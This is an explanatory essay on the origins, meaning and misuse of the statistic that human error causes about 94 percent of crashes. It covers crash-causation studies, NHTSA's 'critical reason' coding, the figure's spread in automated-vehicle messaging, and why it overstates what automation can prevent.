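# Bryant Walker Smith on the claim that human error causes 90 percent of crashes

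## Smith's 2013 post and what the crash studies counted

In crash research, human error means any mistake or impairment of a road user that contributes to a crash, such as glancing at a phone, misjudging a gap in traffic or falling asleep at the wheel. Since the 1970s, researchers who investigate crashes in detail have reported such errors in roughly nine out of ten crashes. People now regularly cite this finding to argue for automated driving, in which a system does all the driving under certain conditions without human supervision. In its shortest form, the claim is that human error causes 90 percent of crashes, though some people put the figure at 93 or 94 percent.

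Bryant Walker Smith is a law professor at the University of South Carolina, a former transportation engineer and an affiliate scholar of the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford. On 18 December 2013 he published *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, a post of about a page, on the Center's blog. He accepted the claim that human error causes some ninety percent of crashes, with the qualification "at least in part". He thought this was "a fine place to start discussions" about the safety potential of automation, but not to end them, and he added four brief reservations about automation itself. Because people often made the claim without enough citation, he listed five places where a reader could check it.

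The words "at least in part" matter because they leave room for other causes, such as ice, a worn tyre or a junction with poor sight lines. Smith kept to this kind of wording four years later, writing in *Automated Driving and Product Liability* (2017) that driver error "plays a role in" some 94 percent of crashes. How far the underlying studies support even this qualified claim depends on what their investigators counted, which differed between studies.

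### The five sources

Smith's list begins with what he called the most thorough analysis of crash causation, *Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents* (Treat, Tumbas and colleagues, 1979), which investigated accidents in Monroe County, Indiana. The list also includes a 1980 study and an annual crash report, both from Britain. Another American study, *The Relative Frequency of Unsafe Driving Acts in Serious Traffic Crashes* (Hendricks, Freedman and colleagues, 2001), examined 723 crashes at four sites in 1996 and 1997. The remaining entry is *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), a report to Congress by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that regulates vehicle safety. In 2015 Smith added a link to a two-page statistical sheet on the same survey, NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle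 Crash Causation Survey* (2015).

| Source | Year | Country | What the investigators counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat and colleagues | 1979 | US | Accidents with a human factor as a definite or probable cause, alone or with others | 90–93% |
| British study, as Smith summarises it | 1980 | UK | Crashes with driver error, pedestrian error or impairment as the main contributory factor | 95% |
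| Hendricks and colleagues | 2001 | US | Crashes that a driver's behaviour caused or contributed to | 99% |
| British crash report, as Smith summarises it | Annual | UK | Any of 78 possible contributing factors, with several or none per crash | No single figure |
| NHTSA | 2008 | US | Crashes whose one "critical reason" lay with a driver | 93%, absent from the text but calculable from its totals |
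| NHTSA (link added in 2015) | 2015 | US | The same, from the same survey | 94% |

The percentages all lie between 90 and 99, but the studies counted different things. The 1980 British study included pedestrians' errors, while Hendricks and colleagues counted only drivers'. They included a crash in their 99 percent (717 of 723) if at least one driver's behaviour merely contributed to it. Of the 1,284 drivers in those crashes, 732 (57 percent) contributed in some way, so more than four in ten had no part in causing their crash.

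The annual British report yields no comparable percentage of crashes. Most of its 78 factors suggest human error, but Smith pointed out that some crashes have several factors on record and others have none.

### What the Tri-Level Study meant by a cause

The Indiana study is named for its three levels of detail. At the lowest level, researchers gathered police reports and other background data on the county. At the second, teams of technicians responded to accidents as they happened and investigated 2,258 at the scene. At the third, a multidisciplinary team independently examined 420 of the same accidents in depth. By the last phase, this team included an automotive engineer, an accident reconstruction specialist and a psychologist. Each member identified causes alone before the team agreed on a common set, and the team rated its confidence in each cause. "Certain" meant about 95 percent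 confidence and "probable" about 80 percent.

The investigators counted a factor as a cause only if they concluded that the accident would not have happened without it, with everything else unchanged. This is the "but for" test from law, and it puts no limit on the number of causes. Treat and colleagues give the example of a driver in heavy traffic who suddenly notices that the car ahead has stopped, brakes, and skids into it. A fault in the master cylinder has left only the rear brakes working. Calculation shows that even poor braking on all four wheels would have stopped the car several feet short, so the brake fault is a cause. The driver's inattention may well be a cause too, because an earlier reaction would also have prevented the accident.

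On this test, the in-depth team found a human factor to be at least a probable cause in 92.6 percent of its accidents, and the on-scene teams in 90.3 percent of theirs. The shares drop to 70.7 and 64.3 percent when only the causes that the investigators felt certain about are counted. Treat and colleagues therefore reported that human errors and deficiencies were a cause in at least 64 percent of accidents and probably in about 90 to 93 percent. When Hendricks and colleagues summarised the study in 2001, they gave only the higher figure.

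What counts as an error also depends on the standard used. The Indiana team compared drivers with someone "alert, sober" who practised good defensive driving, cars with their condition as manufactured, and the environment with good visibility and clear, dry roads. Treat and colleagues admitted that these standards were somewhat arbitrary. They wrote that if they had treated a car with anti-lock, radar-actuated brakes as normal, they would have listed many more vehicle causes for the same crashes.

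They also worried about hindsight. An investigator who knows a crash happened tends to see it as more predictable and easier to avoid than it was. They warned that removing a factor blamed for a certain share of accidents would therefore not necessarily prevent that share.

David Shinar, who co-wrote the study, later complained that people cite it a lot "for the wrong reason". Green quotes him in *Accident Statistics on Driver Error*, a rebuttal of the 94 percent claim, from the discussion after a 1985 conference paper. Shinar said the study identified behaviour that would have prevented the accident had it been different, and "never purported to say that these are the cause". The complaint is a little unfair to readers, since the report has "Causes" in its title and uses the word on nearly every page. But it makes sense if the stress is on "the", because a factor that passes the "but for"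 test is one cause, and the Indiana team often found others in the same crash.

### How NHTSA arrived at 94 percent

By 2005 the Indiana study was old, and it had covered only a small part of the country. Congress authorised NHTSA to run a national survey that would again send researchers to crash scenes. The researchers monitored police and ambulance radio in selected areas at selected times and tried to arrive before anyone had cleared the wreckage.

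The survey included a crash only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight and an ambulance service and the police both responded. The police and at least one of the first three vehicles in the crash had to still be there when the researcher arrived. One of those three vehicles had to be a light passenger vehicle damaged enough to need towing, and a completed police report had to be available. These rules excluded minor scrapes but did not limit the survey to serious crashes. NHTSA estimated that about 48 percent of the drivers had no injury and fewer than 1 percent died.

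The researchers investigated 6,950 crashes in three years. NHTSA set aside those from a start-up period in the first half of 2005 and those found not to meet the criteria, which left 5,471 for the 2008 report and 5,470 for the 2015 sheet. Statisticians gave each crash a weight equal to one divided by its probability of selection, so a crash with a one-in-400 chance of selection represents 400 crashes nationally. The weights add up to about 2,189,000 crashes.

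For each crash in the sample, the researcher described a simple chain of events that ended in the first impact. One link was the critical event, which made the crash imminent, such as a car running off the edge of the road or turning across an intersection. The researcher then looked for the immediate reason for that event, which NHTSA calls the critical reason and describes as "often the last failure in the causal chain". The researcher normally assigned one critical reason per crash and attributed it to a driver, a vehicle or the environment (road or weather). NHTSA conceded that the choice "can be subjective in nature".

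The researchers recorded everything else on a separate list of associated factors, things likely to raise the probability of a crash, such as fatigue, a wet surface, an unfamiliar route or a bald tyre. They noted which factors were present but did not judge whether any of them had contributed to the crash. The survey therefore gives one critical reason for each crash, but no list of causes like the Indiana team's.

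The percentage itself comes from a single division. The 2008 report gives 5,096 crashes with a driver-related critical reason out of 5,471, or 93.1 percent. With the weights applied, the share is 93.3 percent. NHTSA printed neither result, and Smith suspected that the omission was deliberate. The 2015 sheet does print a percentage, and its rounded totals work out as follows:

2,046,000 ÷ 2,189,000 ≈ 0.935

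NHTSA worked from unrounded estimates and gave 94 percent, plus or minus 2.2 percentage points. The change from 93 to 94 therefore reflects no new research or change in how people drive. NHTSA had said in 2008 that its data were still going through final quality checks and that small discrepancies might follow. In the other crashes, the critical reason was a vehicle (2 percent), the environment (2 percent), or unknown (2 percent).

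NHTSA divided the driver-related reasons by type. Recognition errors, such as distraction or a failure to look properly, made up 41 percent of them. Decision errors, such as driving too fast for the conditions or misjudging another car's speed, made up 33 percent, and performance errors, such as overcorrecting the steering, made up 11 percent. Another 7 percent were in a class that NHTSA called non-performance. The most common reason in this class was falling asleep, which made up 3.2 percent of all driver-related reasons in the 2008 report. The class also includes heart attacks and other physical impairments, which made up 2.4 percent. The 94 percent therefore includes heart attacks, which few people would call errors.

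The 2 percent for vehicles is probably the weakest of these numbers. The researchers mostly inferred defects from what they could see on the outside, such as tyres, and did not inspect vehicles in detail. NHTSA cautioned that the result might not represent problems inside the vehicle.

### One crash, one reason

A crash that NHTSA chose as an example shows the effect of the coding rule most clearly. A pickup truck was travelling in the rain along a curving urban highway where four lanes narrowed to three. Its two rear tyres had 1/32 of an inch of tread left. The driver changed down and accelerated to overtake a minivan, felt the rear of the truck slip and lost control. The truck spun across the minivan's path, hit a concrete barrier and bounced back into the minivan's door.

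NHTSA presented this case under the heading of vehicle deficiency. The researcher listed the tyres, the rain, the wet road and the driver's unsuccessful attempt to recover as associated factors. The critical reason was a driver decision error, driving too fast for conditions, so the national totals count the crash only under drivers, not under vehicles or the environment. An investigator using the Indiana method would have asked of each factor whether the truck would have held the road without it. Good tyres, a dry surface or a lower speed might each have been enough. If each would have prevented the crash, it would have counted as a human, a vehicle and an environmental accident at once.

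Other cases in the report follow the same pattern. One driver turned left at night across the path of an oncoming car partly hidden by headlight glare, and the researcher coded a misjudged gap. Another driver turned across the path of a car concealed behind a truck, and the critical reason was that she "turned with obstructed view". Researchers did not always assign the critical reason to the driver. One woman drove through a stop sign that was completely covered by leaves and branches. She had been thinking about an appointment and did not know the road well, but the researcher assigned the critical reason to the road and listed her inattention as an associated factor.

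Road design was the critical reason in only three of the 5,471 crashes, and signs or signals in only five. If a driver sped through fog into a badly laid-out junction, researchers would almost certainly have recorded "too fast for conditions" as the critical reason and listed the fog and the junction as associated factors. Road problems were much more common as associated factors than as critical reasons. Researchers noted at least one for 16.3 percent of vehicles, most often a wet or slick surface.

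In 2017, Smith cited two ways of counting crash causes in neighbouring footnotes. One gives NHTSA's finding that the environment was the critical reason in 2 percent of crashes. The other cites an older analysis, reported by Harry Lum and Jerry Reagan in 1995, that found the roadway was the sole cause of 3 percent of crashes and a partial cause of 31 percent. The categories do not match exactly, since NHTSA's environment includes weather and glare, but the 2 percent is close to the sole-cause figure. When a road and a driver's mistake both contribute to a crash, investigators who can record only one reason will usually choose the mistake, because it tends to come last.

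The Indiana results point the same way.

| Method | Human | Vehicle | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA: one critical reason per crash | 94% | 2% | 2% |
| Treat and colleagues, in-depth team: any number of certain or probable causes | 92.6% | 12.6% | 33.8% |

The Indiana row adds up to 139 percent because one accident could have several causes. The two rows describe different crashes, some thirty years apart, so the comparison is rough. But the human share is nearly the same with or without the one-reason rule, so the rule does not explain the high figure for human error. It does reduce the road and vehicle shares to almost nothing. The Indiana row does not support the conclusion that readers will naturally draw from 94, 2 and 2, that better roads could prevent very few crashes.

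NHTSA warned against such readings in the 2015 sheet, where it said that nobody should take a critical reason for "the cause of the crash" or for a finding of fault against the driver, the vehicle or the environment. For example, the critical reason is attributed to a driver who has a heart attack at the wheel, even though that driver has done nothing blameworthy. Even when a driver is clearly to blame, other people's decisions may also be among the causes. Smith gives the example of a car that crashes at 120 miles per hour. A human chose to drive at that speed, but somebody also built a car capable of reaching it.

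Several NHTSA officials told Smith that they deliberately avoided any mention of causation when they used the survey. He had heard the agency's officials say that "[h]uman error is the critical reason for 93% of crashes". This statement is accurate if the listener knows what a critical reason is and accepts "human error" in place of "driver error", a substitution Smith noted.

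## How the figure spread in government and industry messaging

In 2013 Smith reported that several NHTSA officials were careful not to speak of causes. But less than three years later, the head of the agency said in a press release that human choice or error caused 94 percent of crashes. By 2018 NHTSA was presenting the 94 percent figure on its website as the main reason to expect automated vehicles to save lives.

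### From "critical reason" to "root cause"

Mark Rosekind, then NHTSA's administrator, spoke at a conference on automated vehicles in San Francisco on 20 July 2016. He gave two numbers to explain the agency's interest in the technology. The first was 35,200, the number of people who had died on American roads the year before. The second was 94 percent, the share of crashes that he said could be "tied back to a human choice or error", according to the transcript, NHTSA's *Remarks* (2016). This wording is vaguer than "critical reason", but it still leaves room for other causes. Rosekind's examples were drunk drivers, people who fall asleep at the wheel, speeders in school zones and a man in Oregon who had hit a tree while trying to catch a Pokémon. He then asked the audience to imagine a way to account for all such behaviour, which could "potentially prevent or mitigate 19 of every 20 crashes",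 and called this the promise of automated vehicles. Rosekind had taken a percentage about crashes from 2005 to 2007, rounded it up slightly and used it to estimate how many future crashes the technology might prevent or mitigate.

Two months later the US Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent agency, issued its policy on automated vehicles. NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) uses almost the same wording as the speech: 94 percent of crashes "can be tied to a human choice or error". NHTSA was more careful still in a notice for the Federal Register, the government's official journal, where it wrote that its data "suggest" such a tie. The department's press release, *U.S. DOT Issues Federal Policy for Safe Testing and Deployment* (2016), was the document reporters were most likely to read, and it had the least careful wording. In it Rosekind said, without any new evidence,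 that the crashes "are caused by a human choice or error".

Officials soon applied the number to more serious crashes than most of those in the survey. In July 2017 a NHTSA official, Jack Danielson, told a House committee that "over 90 percent of serious crashes are due to human choice and error", according to *The 94% Error* (2020), an article on the transport news site Streetsblog. That September, Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao introduced the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which replaced the 2016 policy. She wrote that "[t]he major factor in 94 percent of all fatal crashes is human error". The survey was not limited to serious or fatal crashes, so its 94 percent figure does not support either claim.

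Chao also wrote that automated driving would address the "root cause" of these crashes. The original term was "critical reason", which often comes last in the chain of events, whereas a root cause normally comes first. Streetsblog reports that in January 2018 she told Fox Business Network that "94 percent of accidents occur because of human error".

The wording varied rather than getting steadily worse. In a 2019 book that Popular Science excerpted as *Driverless car proponents love this stat. Too bad it's a wreck*, Dan Albert quotes Chao as saying on another occasion that 94 percent of accidents "involve driver error", which is about as accurate as such a short sentence can be. In its testimony *Automated Self Driving Vehicle Revolution*, the National Safety Council said that 94 percent of fatal crashes "have an element of human error", keeping the qualification but also moving the figure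 to fatal crashes, as others had. "Involve" is shorter than "are caused by", so brevity does not explain why so many speakers chose the stronger claim.

### "One critical and tragic fact"

In February 2017 the U.S. Department of Transportation's web page *Automated Vehicles* still had the milder wording "we can tie 94 percent of crashes to human choice". By December 2018 NHTSA had a page called *Automated Vehicles for Safety*, which traced the vehicles' life-saving potential to "one critical and tragic fact", that "94 percent of serious crashes are due to human error". The page said automated vehicles had the potential to "remove human error from the crash equation". NHTSA put the cost of crashes in 2010 at $242 billion in economic activity and another $594 billion in lost life and quality of life, and said that eliminating "the vast majority" of crashes could erase these costs. The page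 omitted the term "critical reason" and the warning about it from NHTSA's 2015 sheet.

Because the claim appeared on the regulator's website, other bodies could repeat it in good faith, and some made it stronger. Drive Ohio, part of Ohio's transport department, cited NHTSA in its 2020 annual report when it said that once automated vehicles join the crash equation, human error "can then be omitted from it". NHTSA had said only that automated vehicles had the potential to do this. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), which represents the state transport departments, called human error "the cause of 94 percent of all serious crashes" in a 2020 video. Its president, Patrick McKenna, told a Senate committee in February 2020 that over 90 percent of fatal crashes were "a result of human error". Streetsblog collected these examples and asked Ohio's department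 about its wording. A spokesman replied with several links to places where NHTSA had made the same claim.

Albert exchanged emails with NHTSA's press office and then spent half an hour on the phone with a representative, who could not explain how the survey's definition differed from the popular version.

Companies used the number to sell the technology. In his 2021 Atlantic article, *The Deadly Myth That Human Error Causes Most Car Crashes*, David Zipper found it in promotional material, press statements and securities filings from companies including General Motors, Google and the start-up Aurora. It is less clear whether Kyle Vogt, a founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, used it himself. Forbes reported that he was driven partly by the death of some 33,000 Americans a year on the roads, "90% of the time because of human error". Albert attributes the figure to Vogt, but the words are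 the magazine's, and Vogt may have put it differently.

A press report attributed a similarly altered claim to Smith himself. The undated report, which Stanford CIS lists as *Silicon Valley likes to "move fast and break things"*, quotes him on the 100 people who die on the road every day. The journalist then paraphrases him as saying that about 90 percent of those deaths "are caused by human error" and that self-driving cars could some day avoid such errors. The paraphrase omits the words "at least in part" and applies a figure for crashes to deaths. Smith may have spoken loosely in the interview, but he kept the qualification in his own writing in both 2013 and 2017, so it seems more likely that the journalist dropped it when summarising him.

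### The case against the slogan

In October 2020 the Vision Zero Network, which campaigns to end road deaths, was starting a social media campaign against the figure. Its director, Leah Shahum, told Streetsblog that the "94 percent myth" distracted people from the deadliest risks, such as badly designed roads and dangerously high speed limits. Streetsblog's article accepted that human error plays a major role in the last failure before a crash, but objected to what officials and engineers did with that finding.

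The article gives the example of a driver going 40 miles per hour at night on a road with a 30 limit but a layout that suits 40. The driver, who recently replaced a small car with a large pickup, turns fast at a junction whose wide corners make this easy. The crossing is poorly lit, and the truck hits and kills a pedestrian who has the signal to walk. An investigator would give the driver's failure to yield as the critical reason. If the corner were tighter, the crossing well lit and the vehicle lower, the driver might still fail to yield, and the critical reason would be the same, but the pedestrian would have a good chance of surviving. So safer roads and vehicles could save many lives while the share of crashes with a driver-related critical reason stayed at 94 percent. This is a better argument against the slogan than saying the number is false, because it holds even if NHTSA's researchers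 coded every crash correctly.

Albert's book quotes Daniel Blower, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, who wrote to him that the driver "is the last thing that can do anything to avoid the crash". Albert takes this to mean that drivers make up for a bad junction every day, and only their rare failures appear in the crash data.

Zipper was more concerned with who benefits from the claim. He argued that blaming drivers shields traffic engineers from scrutiny for dangerous streets, lets carmakers keep selling heavier and taller vehicles, and reduces the pressure on them to make safety equipment standard. He cited a Consumer Reports finding that the average buyer would have to pay $2,500 for blind-spot detection. A 2019 Michigan podcast supports his point about engineers. After a spokesman for the state's transport department guessed that human error accounted for more than 95 percent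 of crashes, an engineering professor agreed and added that very few crashes come from a vehicle or road defect. The one-reason rule makes that conclusion easy to draw, but the Indiana results contradict it.

Zipper also noted that road deaths fell by 36 percent in the European Union between 2010 and 2020, while they rose by more than 10 percent over a decade in the United States. He credited European vehicle rules and road redesign. The comparison does not separate the effects of these measures from other differences, such as how much people drive, but it seems unlikely that a drop in driver error alone explains the European decline.

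People who had used the figure defended it. Iowa's transport department said on its website that human error caused 94 percent of crashes. Its director of traffic and safety, Steve Gent, told Streetsblog that the department was "generalizing the results" and not referring to any individual crash. This does not answer the objection, which was to the generalisation. McKenna said that he meant to stress the part that everyone, including road users and safety professionals, plays in preventing deaths, and not to assign fault. That is a reasonable aim, but a sentence that mentions only human error is unlikely to convey the role of safety professionals. The Ohio spokesman conceded that the number "may not tell the whole story", but added that engineering solutions are "meaningless if drivers don't pay attention". That goes too far, since a barrier or a slower junction also protects people from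 inattentive drivers.

### NHTSA removes the number

The most prominent critic was Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent body that investigates transport accidents. In October 2021 she tweeted "Stop with the 94%!", Vice reported. That December, groups including Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, the Consumer Federation of America and the Center for Auto Safety wrote to Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg. According to Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, they asked for a broad plan to reduce crashes, including safety standards that Congress had ordered but the department had not yet issued. The groups called the 94 percent figure an unacceptable "excuse" for the rise in crashes.

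On 18 January 2022 Homendy told the Associated Press that the Department of Transportation should drop the number. In the AP's report, which a trade paper carried as *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, she called NHTSA's continued use of it "dangerous" and said that "it relieves everybody else of responsibility they have for improving safety". NHTSA replied that it would soon change the wording on its website. It did so within days, according to *'It Ain't 94 Percent'*, a Streetsblog interview with Homendy published on 31 January.

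In the interview, Homendy complained that once NHTSA put the number on its page about automated vehicles, people in the industry used it to argue that "[o]ur car will just fix it". She also thought it made the public fatalistic, because people who hear that drivers are to blame conclude that nobody else can do much. When the interviewer asked for the true percentage, she laughed and said that some crashes do result from road users' decisions, "but it ain't 94 percent", and she offered no other number.

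Whether she was right depends on what the 94 percent measures. It is certainly too high as the share of crashes for which road users alone are responsible, but as the share in which human error plays a part, it is very close to the Indiana team's 92.6 percent. Some critics blurred this difference. Both the Associated Press and Zipper said the claim was that crashes are "solely" due to human error, a word that NHTSA's page did not contain, and Vice called the statistic "made up". Still, "due to human error", with no other cause mentioned, suggests "solely" to most readers.

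The number has not returned to the page. By July 2026, NHTSA was writing there that automated driving systems take the human driver out of "the chain of events that can lead to a crash". This wording puts no percentage on the benefit and is closer to the survey's idea of a crash as a chain.

### The figure in 2026

Others kept using the figure. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, warned a House subcommittee in July 2023 that it would hear industry proponents make the 94 percent claim, and wrote that Homendy had refuted it. Some in the industry had adopted their critics' vocabulary. In December 2023 a business coalition told Buttigieg, in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition letter to USDOT on AVs* (2023), that automated vehicles would advance his department's "Safe System Approach". Homendy had urged this policy, under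 which everyone who shapes the road system shares responsibility for safety, in place of blaming road users.

*Hit the Road, Mac* (2026), the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement of its 4 February 2026 hearing on automated vehicles, put the share of all crashes "attributed to human error" at about 94 percent. NHTSA had dropped the figure four years earlier. The next sentence of the announcement raised the prospect of saving lives "by removing human error from driving". "Attributed to" is milder than "caused by", but the announcement still moves from past crashes to future benefits, as Rosekind did in 2016.

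The industry's statements for the hearing relied on the figure less. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) called human error the leading cause of road deaths but gave no percentage. United for Autonomy (2026), a coalition of industry, disability and other groups, did not mention human error. Both instead cited the more than 145 million miles that automated vehicles had driven on American roads. Without a count of crashes, that mileage is evidence that the technology is in use, but not that it is safe.

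Of the two companies that testified, only the robotaxi company Waymo offered such evidence. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*, Waymo cited its own crash record, while Tesla's witness spoke of the potential to reduce accidents due to human behaviour. Critics had also turned their attention to the cars' actual safety. A month before the hearing, Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, accepted that there were "valid reasons" to think computers could be safer, including that they do not drive drunk, but called for a "reality check" on how safe the cars are.

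## Why the figure does not predict what automation will prevent

When officials and companies move from the causes of past crashes to the benefits of future technology, they rely on an argument that they rarely state in full. Written out, it runs like this:

1. Human error plays a part in about 94 percent of crashes.
2. Automated systems will not make those errors.
3. They will not add errors of their own.
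4. People will travel as much as before.
5. Therefore, about 94 percent of crashes will disappear.

The crash studies support only the first statement. They could not have established the next three, because humans drove the vehicles in the crashes they examined.

Smith never set out the argument this way, but the four reservations in his 2013 post are objections to it. He wrote that humans can be "amazing drivers", that the performance of advanced automation was still unclear, that people can misuse automated vehicles, and that automation "shifts some error from driver to designer". He gave each point only a few words. In his 2017 article on product liability, he said more about automation's performance and the designer's role, and added the problem of travel.

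### How rarely humans crash

The 94 percent figure is the share of today's crashes attributed to driver error. It does not measure how often people crash, or how often computers would crash in their place. If computers drove every car and crashed ten times as often as people do now, driver error would cause none of the crashes, but the roads would be far more dangerous.

Human drivers rarely crash relative to the distance they drive. In an earlier post, *Driving at Perfection* (2012), Smith used rough estimates for 2009: three trillion miles of travel in the United States, 11 million crashes (half of them never reported to the police) and an average of 1.7 vehicles per crash.

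3,000,000,000,000 ÷ (11,000,000 × 1.7) ≈ 160,000

That is one crashed vehicle for every 160,000 miles, or about one crash in 13 years for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year. Over that distance, a driver also brakes for children and steers around debris many times without crashing. Crash researchers do not see these successes. An automated system takes over from the driver in those moments too, so it has to match people's good driving as well as avoid their mistakes.

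Smith also calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they crash less often than conventional cars. To show this with 99 percent confidence, Google's cars would have to drive more than 725,000 miles by themselves, in representative conditions and without incident. A car that crashed at the human rate would have only about a 1 percent chance of going that far without a crash. For fatal crashes, he put the minimum at 300 million miles. At the time, the cars had reportedly driven 1,000 miles without human intervention. Robotaxis have since driven many times the 725,000 miles, and their crash records are much better evidence of what automation will prevent than the percentage of crashes attributed to human error.

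### Old errors and new ones

A computer cannot get drunk or fall asleep. But most of the driver-related reasons in NHTSA's survey were bad decisions or failures to recognise something, and a computer also has to make decisions and recognise things. It will avoid those errors only if it does both better than people.

People can also make mistakes in how they use the technology. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026), his written replies to senators after a February 2026 hearing, Smith described a 2019 crash in which a driver relying on Tesla's driver assistance went through a stop sign and hit two people, killing one. The driver was supposed to be watching the road, so this was not automated driving. An investigator who had to choose one critical reason would probably have blamed the driver, but the jury's verdict included $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

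Smith wrote in 2017 that the line between design failure and driver failure is "often blurry". His example was unintended acceleration, which NHTSA often attributed to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. He pointed out that the design may have contributed, because the brake and accelerator are close together, out of sight and operable only by foot. Automation gives designers a much larger role, because the system they build makes the decisions a driver used to make. Smith expected automation to introduce new errors, including flawed data, buggy code, unreasonable driving decisions and poor communication with other road users.

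Some robotaxis have since failed in unusual ways. *Regulating Robotaxis* (Smith and Wansley, 2026) mentions one that fell into a construction pit, others that got stuck on a flooded road, and one that made an illegal U-turn at a sobriety checkpoint. Developers can correct such faults, but the corrections can introduce new ones. A company that discovers a dangerous fault may have to choose between rushing out an update and taking vehicles off the road, which could leave people without transport they need. Smith and Wansley also observe that every robotaxi in a company's fleet has, in a sense, the same driver, so a fault in that driver can affect the whole fleet at once, whereas one person's bad habit affects one car.

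### Why Smith still expected automation to be safer

Despite these reservations, Smith argued in 2017 that automated driving systems were likely to be "significantly safer than conventional vehicles". He gave five reasons, only one of which depends on the 94 percent figure.

Automated systems may avoid many of the errors people make. Smith hoped that this would outweigh any increase in other errors, such as those from component failures. Drink-driving shows how large the gain could be. Alcohol impairment was a factor in 31 percent of American road deaths in 2014. A driver at the legal limit is nearly four times as likely to crash as a sober one, and a driver at twice the limit is nearly fourteen times as likely.

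Another reason is that regulators and customers would probably not accept automated driving unless it was safer. NHTSA's administrator had suggested that it should be at least twice as safe. Smith added that a system is not safer just because a company has put it on the market.

He also expected developers to learn from the whole fleet's experience and correct faults, including those spread by shared software, by updating every vehicle over the air. Conventional recalls, which usually require a trip to a repair shop, reach only about 75 percent of affected vehicles. He thought companies would maintain the vehicles better and replace them sooner, since they would run many of them in fleets or stay involved with them after sale.

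His last reason is that automation may make the crashes that still happen less harmful. Automated vehicles may drive more slowly, and two developers had told Smith that theirs would not move unless everyone inside wore a seatbelt. In 2014, people without seatbelts were 13 percent of travellers but nearly half of the vehicle occupants killed. A seatbelt requirement could therefore save many lives without preventing any crashes, and a percentage of crashes cannot measure that benefit.

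Smith attached several caveats to his prediction. Early systems might work only in limited conditions and not, for example, in snow. A cyberattack could affect many vehicles at once. Minor crashes might become more common even as serious ones became rarer, though that could still be a net benefit. Smith estimated that replacing 10,000 deaths with 100,000 minor injuries would save society about $86 billion.

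He also questioned the usual comparison of automated driving with an unassisted human driver. Corey Harper and colleagues, whom he cites, estimated that three warning systems (for blind spots, lane departures and forward collisions) could prevent or make less severe as many as 1.3 million US crashes a year if every car had them and they worked perfectly. If drivers with these systems crash less, automation has fewer crashes left to prevent.

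Smith warned that "should be safer" does not mean "will be safer", because "surprises abound on roads as well as in software". In 2017, he considered it premature to say, on the evidence then available, that driverless cars were already safer, but he still expected them to become so.

### An illustration with numbers

A simple formula shows how much the missing premises matter. It assumes that crashes rise in proportion to travel and that every vehicle is automated. Smith also assumed full automation to simplify his own analysis, and called it "pure fantasy."

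Remaining crashes = (1 − 0.94 × share of error crashes avoided + new crashes) × change in travel

The result and the new crashes are both shares of today's total, with new crashes counted before any change in travel. The part in brackets is the crash rate per mile with automation, relative to today's. The inputs below are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Error crashes avoided | New crashes | Travel | Crashes remaining |
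|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | Unchanged | 6% |
| 70% | 5% | Unchanged | 39% |
| 70% | 5% | 6% more | 42% |
| 70% | 5% | 20% more | 47% |

Only the top row matches the popular argument. In the bottom row, (1 − 0.658 + 0.05) × 1.2 ≈ 0.47, so about 47 percent of the original number of crashes would remain. That is nearly eight times as many as in the top row, although both rows use the same 94 percent figure. Even so, crashes would fall by more than half, which would be a large improvement.

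Smith pointed out in 2017 that if automation halves the crash rate while travel doubles, the total number of crashes stays the same. He thought travel might increase because automation could make it cheaper, less stressful or more productive. Some vehicles might also travel with no one inside, for instance to deliver goods or to return home after dropping someone off.

Researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington combined 26 earlier studies, which together predicted about 6 percent more vehicle miles after a major shift to automated vehicles, according to Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2026). The predicted increase was still more than 5 percent if people used shared automated taxis instead of their own cars. The researchers warned, however, that empty trips could as much as double the miles driven in an average city. Riggs, in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, objects that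 this literature consists mostly of simulations rather than evidence from vehicles in operation. The actual change could therefore be higher or lower than 6 percent, but that uncertainty is no reason to assume that travel will stay the same.

### One crash with several causes

A single cause is even harder to identify when one of the drivers is a machine. In his answers to senators, Smith described a 2023 crash in which a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and a Cruise robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet. He used the crash to make a point about honesty, because Cruise had told regulators and journalists about the other driver but not about the dragging. The crash also shows how human and machine errors can combine.

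Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the events from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The pedestrian stepped into a crosswalk in San Francisco against the signal. As she crossed in front of the robotaxi, it accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour because its software predicted she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Oncoming traffic stopped her in the next lane, where the human driver hit her at 21.7 miles per hour without braking first.

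The robotaxi had been tracking both the car and the pedestrian, but its software did not account for a possible collision between them. The car hit her and sent her into the robotaxi's lane. Immediate braking would have avoided a second collision, but the system took about half a second to send the command, and the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after the robotaxi stopped, it began to pull over with her underneath.

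Cruise's investigators wrote that the accident would not have occurred "but for" the human driver. Koopman calls this "narrowly true" but incomplete. By the Indiana team's test, the pedestrian's decision to cross and the robotaxi's late braking also caused the second collision, because she would have escaped it if either had not happened. The robotaxi then moved again, which was a further cause of the dragging.

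Under NHTSA's method, the chain of events ends with the first impact, which here was between the human driver's car and the pedestrian. The robotaxi braked late, ran her over and dragged her after that impact, so none of this could have been the critical reason. If a researcher had assigned that reason to the human driver, the crash would have counted towards the 94 percent despite the robotaxi's part in it.

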